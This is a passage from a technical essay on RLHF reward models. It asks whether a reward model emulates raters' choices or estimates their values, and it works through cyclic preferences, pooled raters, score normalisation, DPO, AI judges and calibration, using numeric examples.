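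A rater reads two answers and chooses one, and an emulator can do the same. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a network they call a preference model. It takes a prompt and two answers as input and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first answer. The model does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption and does not need to score each answer separately.

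This matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because the differences A − B, B − C and C − A add to zero and so can't all be positive. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% each time. A preference model can predict the correct 67%, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.64.

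The scores in such a case also depend on which pairs the raters saw. A gets the highest score if they rarely compare C with A, and B does if they rarely compare A with B. Munos and colleagues show that a reward model can depend on the distribution of answers in the training data even with unlimited data, whereas a preference model essentially does not.

Someone who assumes that every answer has a score may even mistake a cycle for an order effect. Suppose the three raters see A first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The log odds of choosing the first answer add up to 2.08 across the three pairs. The method for separating scores from order would attribute this to a bonus of 0.69 for whichever answer comes first, even though none of the raters favors the first answer. Showing each pair in both orders would distinguish a cycle from an order effect.

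Preference models have costs of their own. To compare 16 answers with one another, a reward model needs 16 evaluations and a preference model needs 120. Language models that read two answers in sequence may also give a different verdict when the answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, answer $a$ gets two numbers, $u_a$ and $w_a$, and the log odds of preferring $a$ to $b$ are

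$$s(a,b) = u_a w_b - w_a u_b$$

Swapping the answers only reverses the formula's sign. If $w$ equals 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to $u_a - u_b$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. More generally, each answer's two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a page. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle, and the right length gives exactly the 67% in the example.

On a set of cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues built, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. The first result shows what each model can represent, but not how often raters produce cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that cycles appear in human judgments. Munos and colleagues say that researchers have long studied whether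 individuals have cyclic preferences, and stress that a group can have them even if none of its members does. Where cycles are rare, a single score may predict choices about as well as Zhang and colleagues' model, with less computation.

Engineers who give up scores also need something else for the policy to maximize. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the three-answer example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. So a developer can train a policy from human comparisons without using a score at any stage. For an emulator, using a score is a design choice, but if the score were an estimate of something that raters really have, leaving it out should lose something important.

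### Scores as a distribution over answers

A position between the two readings comes from Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They start from the Luce choice rule, a hypothesis from mathematical psychology. It says that a person has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$, which gives every possible answer a probability, and chooses between two answers in proportion to those probabilities:

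$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(a) + p^*(b)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r(a) = \log p^*(a)$. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if the rater follows this rule, and every pair of answers has some chance of coming up for comparison, then the expected training loss reaches its lowest possible value when

$$e^{r(a)} \propto p^*(a) \quad \text{for every answer } a$$

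The proof starts from the fact that the loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability equals the rater's for every pair. The log odds are then equal too, so $r(a) - r(b) = \log p^*(a) - \log p^*(b)$. Rearranging gives $r(a) - \log p^*(a) = r(b) - \log p^*(b)$. Since this holds for every pair, $r - \log p^*$ is the same constant for all answers. Taking exponentials shows that $e^{r(a)}$ is proportional to $p^*(a)$.

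A test of the result used a simulated rater whose distribution had two humps. After 32,768 comparisons, the exponentiated scores of a small network closely followed both humps.

On this account, scores represent relative probabilities under $p^*$. If the rater prefers A to B 73% of the time, A is 2.7 times as probable as B. Like the parameter reading, this account assumes that something underlies the choices, and it needs a choice rule to infer what that is. But $p^*$ is a distribution of preferred answers and need not measure how much good an answer does anyone. Psychologists have also tried to recover such distributions by sampling. In 2007 Sanborn and Griffiths used people's choices as the accept-or-reject step of a sampling algorithm, so that the chosen items are a sample from $p^*$ if the choice rule holds.

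On this account, a developer who wants answers in the proportions that the rater's distribution implies doesn't need reinforcement learning, because the exponentiated scores already describe that policy, apart from a normalizing constant. Under the Luce rule, the best policy for the usual reinforcement learning objective is instead proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,p^*(a)^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau$ at 0.1, if one answer is twice as probable as another under $p^*$, the ratio of their probabilities under this policy is 1,024 times the ratio under the reference model.

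The choice rule may be wrong, for example when texts differ in length. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), so longer sentences tend to be less probable. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated rater. Under the Luce rule, it chose sentences of 20 tokens or fewer over sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time, although it would almost never write a short sentence itself. When they adjusted the rule for length, the figure fell to 5%. They also prove more generally that training can recover $p^*$ under the adjusted rule and many others, provided that the rater and the model follow the same rule.

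### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues then looked at a case where the rule is right for each rater but wrong for the group. Two people compare coffees served at random temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other hot, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. The researchers trained a model on the pooled comparisons as if one person had made them all, and it learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes.

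The reason is clearer if we compare this pair with a single person who likes both iced and hot coffee. On the researchers' temperature scale, iced coffee is centred on −2.5 and hot coffee on 2.5, and the hot-coffee drinker makes 60% of the choices. Their distributions imply these probabilities for a cup at 0:

| Choice | One person who likes both | Two people pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Iced over lukewarm | 98% | 40% |
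| Hot over lukewarm | 96% | 57% |

The single person nearly always rejects the lukewarm cup. In the pooled data, the hot-coffee drinker prefers it to iced coffee, and the iced-coffee drinker prefers it to hot coffee. Both also prefer it to anything at the extremes of the scale, so it wins many of its comparisons and ends up with a high score.

The pooled choices even contain a cycle. The cup at 1.25 beats the cup at 2.5 in 59% of choices, the cup at 0.5 beats the cup at 1.25 in 54%, and the cup at 2.5 beats the cup at 0.5 in 53%. No single scale can reproduce this cycle, although each person's own scale is consistent. A network that must give each temperature one score therefore emulates the group poorly and is also a poor guide to either person's preferences.

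The researchers found the same problem with language. They simulated two raters with language models, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50, and adjusted the choice rule for length. They then trained a third model on 32,768 comparisons, about half from each rater. It wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater would. When they instead simulated a single rater who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both and mostly avoided medium lengths. The text was real, but the raters were artificial and disagreed only about length, so the experiment shows that pooling can cause this failure but not how often it does.

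In the coffee example, they separated the two people without a record of who had made each choice. But they had to specify in advance that there were two groups, and their method failed on the sentences. They suggest recording each rater's identity and giving it to the model as another input. Finding that the choices came from different people would be like finding, in a computer experiment, that some of the runs came from a different version of the code.

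Later work has tried to remove the restriction to one score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) divides preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* builds on Zhang and colleagues' model and keeps several dimensions of preference separate while training the policy, instead of adding them into one number at the start. Such models could match the pooled percentages for coffee more closely. They still couldn't distinguish a divided group from an undecided individual without information about who made each choice, since either could produce a 57% preference for hot coffee.

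### When the rater is wrong

The main objection to the emulator reading is that a perfect emulator copies the rater's mistakes. If a rater working from memory picks a confident falsehood over a hesitant truth 60% of the time, the perfect emulator gives the falsehood the higher score, and a policy trained against it will learn to write confident falsehoods.

Buyl and colleagues found some evidence that reward models copy human lapses. They took 21 principles of helpfulness and harmlessness for chatbots and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two answers better fitted each. When at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, they counted choosing the second answer as arbitrary. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, human raters made arbitrary choices in 28.9% of these cases, and three reward models did so in 21% to 23%.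 In PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the figure was 14.4% for humans and 13% to 14% for the two reward models that the researchers trained themselves.

The lower figures for the first dataset may mean that fitting a model averages out some random errors while leaving the errors that raters share. But similar totals don't show that people and models went wrong on the same pairs. The standard is also questionable, because neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it. Some of what Buyl and colleagues count as arbitrary may be reasonable disagreement with GPT-4o.

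Proponents of this reading reply that developers should blame the choice of rater, not the emulator. If a climate simulation has a bug, its developers should fix the simulation and run it again. Likewise, if the rater who picks falsehoods 60% of the time would do so only 10% of the time with a search engine and a few more minutes, developers should collect comparisons under those conditions and train the reward model on them. On this view, "the rater" includes a person, their instructions, their time limit and the tools available to them.

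Developers already make such choices. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters by four criteria, one of which was agreement with its own researchers, while Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Some developers now use language models as cheaper raters. The judgments also depend on what raters are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety, and the rate of arbitrary choices was 20% for helpfulness and 14% for safety. Part of that gap must come from the principles, many of which concern harm, but it shows that the instructions to raters help determine which judgments there are to emulate.

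This reply requires developers to pay for new comparisons, because the old ones describe judgments made under the old conditions, whereas someone using a choice model can sometimes subtract a known error from the data they already have. It also assumes that developers can tell which raters are better. For factual questions, they can check raters against known answers. For contested questions of value, preferring one group of raters to another is itself a judgment about what the system should do, and emulating either group accurately can't settle which group to prefer.

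The reply is weakest where no available person can judge the answers, for instance when a proof is too long for anyone to follow. Better conditions may help, but at some point there may be no better rater to emulate. Under the parameter reading, one could still try to infer the value behind flawed choices, but this requires a correct model of the flaws, which is hard to obtain when nobody can say which choices were mistakes.

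## Which reading fits how reward models are built and used

Developers rarely have to say whether they are estimating a rater's values or predicting a rater's answers, but some of their choices suit one aim better than the other. A choice is evidence for one reading only if a developer with the other aim would have chosen differently. Much of the pipeline would be the same under either aim, so the useful evidence comes from a few decisions about instructions, labels and scores.

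Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) document many of these decisions in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters at Nvidia, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model for the preference-based stage.

### Telling raters how to judge

Developers of language models give instructions to the people whose preferences they collect, whereas an economist studying how commuters value the bus wouldn't tell them when to take it. Lambert describes how a company buying preference data first agrees with its vendor on long, detailed instructions that set priorities and cover corner cases. In a typical six-week contract, part of the first weeks goes to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

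This is a sensible way to prepare a simulator, because you decide what the procedure should do and stop changing it before you pay for the production runs. But it is odd if the aim is to find out what people value, since some of the discarded judgments may be honest reports of values the buyer didn't want.

A defender of the parameter reading can fairly say that a guideline defining "helpful" just clarifies the question, as a good survey does. But a guideline that ranks truthfulness above friendliness settles part of the verdict in advance. If raters obey it, the value function behind their choices belongs largely to whoever wrote the guideline. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values. The parameter reading fits better where developers give little guidance, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers.

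### Pooling the labels

If a value function belongs to a person, anyone estimating it should record who made each choice. The standard loss doesn't include that information. In the usual formula, which Wang, Lee and colleagues use, the probability of a choice depends only on the prompt and the two answers.

About 46,000 of the researchers' 82,000 pairs come from two public datasets of human annotations, but some of the others have no human rater. For these, a language model rewrote a prompt to be slightly off-topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten version. The researchers paired that answer with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt and labelled the strong model's answer as worse. Because a rule produced these labels, a network trained on the mixture does not estimate any single person's values. One can still call it an emulator of a procedure that combines the judgments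 of several groups of people with a rule.

Pooling raters' judgments fits the emulator reading better than the inferred-parameter reading, but neither the emulator reading nor its aim of prediction gives a reason to pool. A rater's identity often helps predict their judgment, so anyone building an emulator would want to keep it as an input. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it.

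Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B gets more Borda points than A, 7 to 6. If all three pairs come up equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices also scores B highest. It predicts that A will beat B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The model fails to emulate the group even though each rater's preferences are consistent and the majority's preferences contain no cycle. A model that predicts each pair directly could emulate the group.

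### What the loss keeps and discards

The logistic loss itself suits both readings, for reasons that come from the shared likelihood. What developers discard before applying it is more revealing.

Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of perhaps five or eight points. According to Lambert, developers most commonly keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The Llama 2 team kept some of the information about strength by subtracting a margin from the difference between the reward model's scores. If one answer is rated 5 and the other 2, the margin can be 3, so the reward model has to score them further apart. The Llama 3 team removed the margin because its benefit had diminished at larger scale.

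Wang, Lee and colleagues also drop ties from one of the public datasets they use, which has 40,000 pairs rated from −3 to 3. They remove the pairs rated 0, where the two answers are about equally good, and keep 36,000. Ties would be useful both for estimating values, because they show where two values are close, and for emulating raters, because "about the same" is one of the judgments raters make. The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, which is a practical reason to drop them that doesn't come from either reading.

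### Shifting and rescaling the scores

Before using the scores to train a policy, developers usually transform them. Wang, Lee and colleagues sample eight answers to each prompt, score them all, and compute

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that very large values can make the policy change too aggressively, while tiny ones can make learning stall. Subtracting the group's mean also gives an answer credit for scoring above the average for the same prompt, rather than for a high absolute score.

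Subtracting the mean is harmless on both readings, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes those differences. For example, if one prompt's two answers score 0 and 0.1, the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time. If another prompt's two answers score 0 and 3, it predicts 95%. After the division, both prompts have the same pair of scores, so the slight preference influences the policy as strongly as the overwhelming one.

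Neither reading recommends this division, because the size of a score difference is worth keeping under both. If scores measure value, it shows how much better an answer is, and if they predict choices, it shows how reliably raters will choose that answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also gives a statistical reason against the division. It models each score as a true utility plus noise, and shows that the division can magnify the noise when scores are tightly clustered. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers in a test with a Bradley–Terry-style reward. The word "utility" belongs to the parameter reading, but the result doesn't depend on that reading, because the division would magnify an emulator's errors in the same way.

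The scale causes more trouble when developers add a reward model's score to other rewards. *FLOORA* (2026) describes a language model for architectural design, trained on a learned preference score together with checks on geometry and function. The checks give values between 0 and 1, while the preference score has no limit. Without rescaling, the preference score grew much larger than the values from the checks, and the designs did substantially worse on geometry and function. The researchers tried several scales and found that moderate ones worked.

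Someone has to decide how much a correct wall counts relative to rater preference, and comparisons between two answers don't provide that weighting unless raters actually weigh the wall's correctness against their other preferences. Normalizing each reward separately doesn't avoid the decision. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that under one such method, a reward's weight on each prompt is inversely proportional to its standard deviation among the sampled answers. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the preference score and 0.5 for the geometry check, preference gets five times the weight on that prompt, and a different weight on the next.

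Wang, Lee and colleagues also use the score's lack of limits to enforce a rule. If a prompt is in English and the answer contains words in another language, they replace the answer's score with the lowest in the batch minus 10. This puts the answer last, as they intend, but it also shrinks the differences among the other answers. If the other seven have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the eighth gets −10, dividing by the new standard deviation reduces the differences among the seven to about a tenth of what they would otherwise have been. Developers would not alter the score this way if they were treating it as a measurement of value or a forecast. At this stage it is a control signal, which they adjust until training works.

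### Maximizing the average score

The usual objective trains a policy to maximize its average reward model score, minus any penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is the strongest evidence in the pipeline for reading the reward model as an inferred parameter. Maximizing the average makes sense if scores measure how much value an answer has, but it's less clear why anyone should average them if they only predict which answer a rater will choose.

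Suppose we compare two policies with a standard answer that scores 0. The first always writes answers that score 1. The second writes answers that score 4 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 1.5.

| Policy | Average score | Chance that raters prefer its answer to the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 4 or −1, equally often | 1.5 | 63% |

The second policy scores higher on the objective, although raters would choose the first policy's answers more often. A developer who cared only about raters' choices would maximize a policy's chance of winning comparisons, as methods that look for a Nash equilibrium do.

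Taking the average is justified only if the scores measure utility in a strict sense. Lambert points to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says roughly that a person whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. He also notes that human preferences may not meet those conditions. In addition, raters only compare one answer with another. Nobody asks them whether they would take a guaranteed answer of middling quality over a gamble between a good one and a bad one, so the log odds of their choices needn't match the utilities that such gambles would reveal.

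Formal work often assumes that what raters value is also what the designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* posits a true reward, supposes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that reward, and defines the goal as maximizing its average. This is the parameter reading with that assumption added. Wang, Lee and colleagues more cautiously call the score a "proxy metric" for quality. They leave mathematics and competitive programming out of the preference stage because rules and tests can check those answers more reliably. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered performance on a 2025 mathematics competition by about 2%.

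Some developers compare reward model scores across prompts, which neither reading supports. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each prompt, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the language model on them. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. One can keep the best answer to each prompt or the five highest-scoring answers overall. The second method keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. But raters only compared answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to the fifth prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged while moving those answers to the top of the overall list. Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids this problem.

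### Reward models that write a critique

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers, writes a critique of each and then gives a verdict. Developers typically train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the human label. Since it can pick one answer over another without scoring either, it looks like a purer emulator than a Bradley–Terry network.

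However, a reward model may reach the same verdict as the rater for different reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The generative model called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human critique also favoured the first, but because the second contained historical errors. The paper found that, across leading models from 2025, 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, because it is hard to reach the right number by bad reasoning, whereas it is easy to guess correctly between two options.

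Their measure is somewhat harsh because it judges a critique by its resemblance to the human one, so a model that noticed a real fault the human missed could be marked wrong. They checked the measure against 49 hand-labelled examples, and its best versions agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time.

Whether a flawed critique matters depends on what the model is for. An emulator of verdicts only needs to get the verdict right, but rewarding it for matching human critiques can help it do so. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques shared the human's main arguments. In tests on two small models, models trained this way predicted human verdicts better than those trained on verdicts alone. This makes sense for an emulator, because a critique is another output of the human rater and carries far more information than a one-bit verdict.

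The parameter reading can also apply to critiques. A critique such as "The second answer contains historical errors" is evidence about what the rater values, and interpreting it doesn't require a formula for noisy choice. But people's stated reasons may not be their actual ones, so a model could learn to reproduce raters' explanations very well and we could still learn little from it about what drives their choices.

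### AI judges and rubrics

Many developers now use a language model instead of a human rater. They give the model the prompt, the two answers and instructions much like those a person would get, and ask it to choose. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and that an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

An AI judge stands in for an expensive human rater, much as an emulator stands in for a simulator. But statisticians fit an emulator to runs of the simulator it replaces, while a prompted judge may have been given no comparisons made by the raters it replaces. The judge is more like a second simulator, cheaper and built differently. If a developer trains a reward model on the judge's choices, the reward model emulates the judge. On the parameter reading, the reward model would estimate what the judge values, which is not what most developers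 are trying to learn.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, replacing people with an AI judge reduces the noise and increases the discrepancy. This is risky for anyone who plans to collect a lot of data, because more data averages out the noise but not the discrepancy. The difference in bias may also explain why, as Lambert reports, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage even though academic studies find that AI preferences work about as well.

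The parameter reading says that values are inferred from choices, but some methods with AI judges start with the values and use them to produce the choices. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle from the list. The values don't need to be inferred because people have already written them down.

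Rubrics take this further by listing criteria for one prompt, often with a weight for each. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and also includes clear and engaging writing as a criterion. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which concerns long research reports, a judge model scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning maximizes the weighted result. The developers have stated the intended value themselves or had a language model state it, so the only thing left to predict is whether an answer meets each item.

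*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) returns to human preferences. It trains a model to write rubrics and rewards a rubric when its scores rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected, so the rubric is fitted to human choices. But one comparison is only weak evidence about a whole rubric. If the preferred report was both longer and more accurate, a rubric that rewards length and one that rewards accuracy will both pass.

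### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the policy that would be best under the usual objective, with $\tau$ as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give this policy as

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(q,a)/\tau}$$

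Here $Z(q)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which any given policy would be the best:

$$r(q,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)} + \tau \log Z(q)$$

An answer's implied reward is high if the policy has become more likely to write it than the reference model was. The second term would be hopeless to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. That leaves a loss in which only the policy and the reference model appear:

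$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid q)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid q)}\right)$$

Raheja and Pochhi describe standard RLHF as making two approximations. It turns comparisons into a score for each answer, and it relies on a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. DPO removes the second approximation and keeps the first. In the terms used for computer experiments, it keeps the human choice model and drops the emulator. The analysis of the Tomsk accident also inferred a parameter without an emulator. A developer who runs DPO on a fixed dataset never uses the network to predict how a rater would judge a new answer, which is an emulator's main purpose.

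This supports only the weak version of the parameter reading. The implied reward is undefined for any answer that the reference model would never write, and Raheja and Pochhi add that it is unreliable where the reference model's probability is small. If the reward were a fact about a rater, its existence wouldn't depend on which language model a developer started from. A defender of the parameter reading can reply that the formula is just a way of writing the reward down, and that with enough data, different reference models would lead to the same differences in reward between answers. This reply works for answers that both models can write.

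A close relative of DPO suggests that developers are not strongly committed to a particular choice model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, $(z-1)^2$, where $z$ is the implied reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If raters split 70 to 30, DPO's expected loss is lowest when the implied reward of the majority's answer is 0.85 higher than the other's, and IPO's when it is 0.4 higher. Either number can be converted back into 70%, so both work for predicting choices, but as measures of value they are conflicting estimates of how much better the answer is. Raheja and Pochhi justify IPO on the grounds that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic, not that people choose by a different rule. Kahneman–Tversky optimization is an exception, because it takes its loss from prospect theory, a psychological account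 of how people weigh gains and losses.

### Both readings, at different layers

The two readings may be compatible. In the full method of Kennedy and O'Hagan, statisticians emulate a simulator and infer a parameter in the same analysis. Hutchings, Bingham and Lawrence (2024) illustrate the method in *Fast Emulation and Modular Calibration for Simulators with Functional Response* with balls dropped from a tower. Their simulator predicts how long a ball takes to fall, given its radius and drag coefficient. They run it for many combinations of the two and fit an emulator to the results. They then take noisy observations of five balls of known radius, treat the drag coefficient as unknown, and look for the value at which the emulator matches the observations.

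The method requires knowing the drag in every simulator run, because the emulator learns the effect of drag from those values. Hutchings and colleagues use a version called modular calibration, which fits the emulator to the simulator runs alone before using the observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan fitted everything together. Separating the steps makes sense when there are many runs and few observations. Hutchings and colleagues' main application has 20,000 runs of a code that simulates metal plates colliding, and one experiment for each of three set-ups.

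Applying this to reward models is an extrapolation, since Hutchings and colleagues write only about physical simulators. You can't set a rater's concern for accuracy to 0.3 and record what they choose, but you can tell raters to judge by stated criteria. Each of their comparisons is then something like a simulator run at a known setting.

Imagine pairs in which answer A is more accurate and answer B is shorter. Suppose raters choose A this often, depending on their instructions:

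| Instruction | Weight on accuracy | Choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only by brevity | 0 | 20% |
| Weigh both equally | 0.5 | 60% |
| Judge only by accuracy | 1 | 90% |

An emulator trained on such data would take the instruction as an input, along with the prompt and the answers. Suppose a new group of people judges similar pairs without instructions and chooses A 75% of the time. Interpolating between the last two rows gives a weight of 0.75. The emulator predicts how people choose at each weight, and calibration infers the weight for people whose values nobody specified.

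The advantage of this design is that it estimates the human choice model from data, whereas the parameter reading normally has to assume one, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters who must judge only by accuracy still choose B 10% of the time, through haste or misreading, and the emulator learns that error rate. It would also learn a habit of favouring the first answer on the screen.

However, the method would require raters to follow their instructions, and Lambert leaves open whether they do. The criteria would have to include whatever the uninstructed people care about, because weights on accuracy and brevity can't represent a concern for kindness. Both groups would also have to make similar errors. If people without instructions read less carefully, the method would count the resulting differences in their choices as differences in values. Adding a discrepancy term might not help.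 When Hutchings and colleagues gave their simulator a wrong exponent, so that it differed systematically from the observations, the emulator and the discrepancy term could compensate for each other on some datasets and yield similar predictions from very different parameters.

Even a successful analysis would show only that people choose as though someone had told them to give accuracy a weight of 0.75. Whether they actually have such a weight is again the question of whether a parameter is physical or a tuning parameter.

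Parts of this design already exist. One of the datasets in the Nvidia mixture has separate human annotations for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which come close to judgments at known settings. An AI judge also has a setting, its principle or rubric, which a developer can change. Training a model to write rubrics that reproduce human preferences can therefore be seen as calibrating the judge, with the human comparisons as the field observations. No emulator is necessary if the judge takes little compute to run.

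The nearest work with human-style raters is the family of rater-specific reward models that Freedman builds on. Each rater $n$ gets a reward function of the form

$$r_n(q,a) = w_{n1}v_1(q,a) + w_{n2}v_2(q,a) + \dots + w_{nK}v_K(q,a)$$

All raters share the functions $v_1$ to $v_K$, called reward bases, and differ only in their weights. A developer who has recorded which rater made each choice can fit the bases and weights together using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. To add a new rater, the developer keeps the bases fixed and estimates that rater's $K$ weights by logistic regression. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that as few as ten comparisons can be enough.

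Freedman wants to keep AI systems from locking in the values of one period. In a proof of concept, she simulates raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by setting their weights on six moral concerns. A "traditionalist" group from the 16th century has a typical weight of −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on authority, while a "progressive" group from the 21st has 1.2 and −0.4. At each decision, a jury of these rater-specific models ranks the candidate answers and votes. This replaces the hidden Borda count with a voting rule that people can inspect and change.

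Much like modular calibration, the method first fits a shared predictor, then holds it fixed while estimating a few numbers about a particular person. But the first stage has no known settings, because the bases and the original raters' weights are both unknown. Doubling a basis and halving everyone's weight on it would therefore change no prediction. Freedman notes that the bases aren't inherently interpretable. Comparing two raters' weights on a basis can show that they differ, but not what they differ about. Adding some raters who are told to judge by a single criterion might anchor the bases, and would bring the method closer to what Kennedy and O'Hagan intended.

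### A verdict for each stage

On balance, developers collect data as if they were building an emulator, then optimize the model's score as if it measured value. The two-layer reading describes a better-designed experiment more than current practice. These conclusions depend on practices that could change, so the last column gives a change or finding that would alter each one.

| Practice | Better fit | What would change the verdict |
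|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Emulator | Evidence that raters follow their own values anyway |
| Pooling labels without identities | Neither, though the emulator reading tolerates it better | Recording who made each choice and modelling each rater |
| Logistic loss on score differences | Both | Choosing the loss by testing theories of how people choose |
| Subtracting the group's mean score | Both | Comparisons that fix an absolute zero, such as "better than no answer" |
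| Dividing by the standard deviation | Neither | Keeping the original scale, which would suit both |
| Maximizing the average score | Parameter | Maximizing the chance of winning a comparison |
| Generative reward models | Emulator, of critiques as well as verdicts | Evidence that critiques give raters' real reasons |
| AI judges | Emulator, but of the judge once a network learns from its choices | Fitting the judge to human comparisons |
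| Rubrics | Neither, since developers state the value | Fitting the rubric to human comparisons |
| Direct preference optimization | Parameter, in the weak version | Using the implied reward to judge new answers |
| Rater-specific reward models | Two layers, in part | Adding raters who judge by known criteria |

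## What comparison data can identify under each reading

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the same process would determine its value. The calibration parameter in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation isn't identifiable. The equation models observations as a simulator's output at some setting $\theta$ plus a discrepancy, and O'Hagan points out that any $\theta$ fits perfectly if the discrepancy is defined as the difference between reality and the simulator's output.

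His example is a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The simulator is $\theta x$ and the machine's true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. With $\theta$ at 0.65 the simulator predicts 2.60, so the discrepancy is −0.43. With $\theta$ at 0.5 it predicts 2.00, and the discrepancy is +0.17. In both cases the prediction and the discrepancy add up to the real output, and the discrepancy can be chosen to make this true at every other level of effort. Unlimited data would therefore determine the sum throughout the observed range, but not $\theta$.

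Leaving out the discrepancy makes $\theta$ identifiable, but its estimate converges to a false value. With unlimited observations at efforts between 0.1 and 2, O'Hagan's estimate converges to 0.605, and with efforts between 2 and 6 it converges to 0.529. The statistical uncertainty shrinks to zero in both cases.

The alternative is to assume something about the discrepancy. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, fix its average in advance and show that different choices define different parameters. For O'Hagan's machine at efforts from 0 to 4, an average discrepancy of zero gives an efficiency of 0.57, and an average of −0.15 gives the true 0.65. You would have to know something about friction to choose between them. A tuning parameter doesn't have this problem, because it only has to make the model fit the data.

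For a reward model, the corresponding equation for the log odds of choosing answer $a$ over answer $b$ is

$$\ell(a,b) = r(a) - r(b) + \delta(a,b)$$

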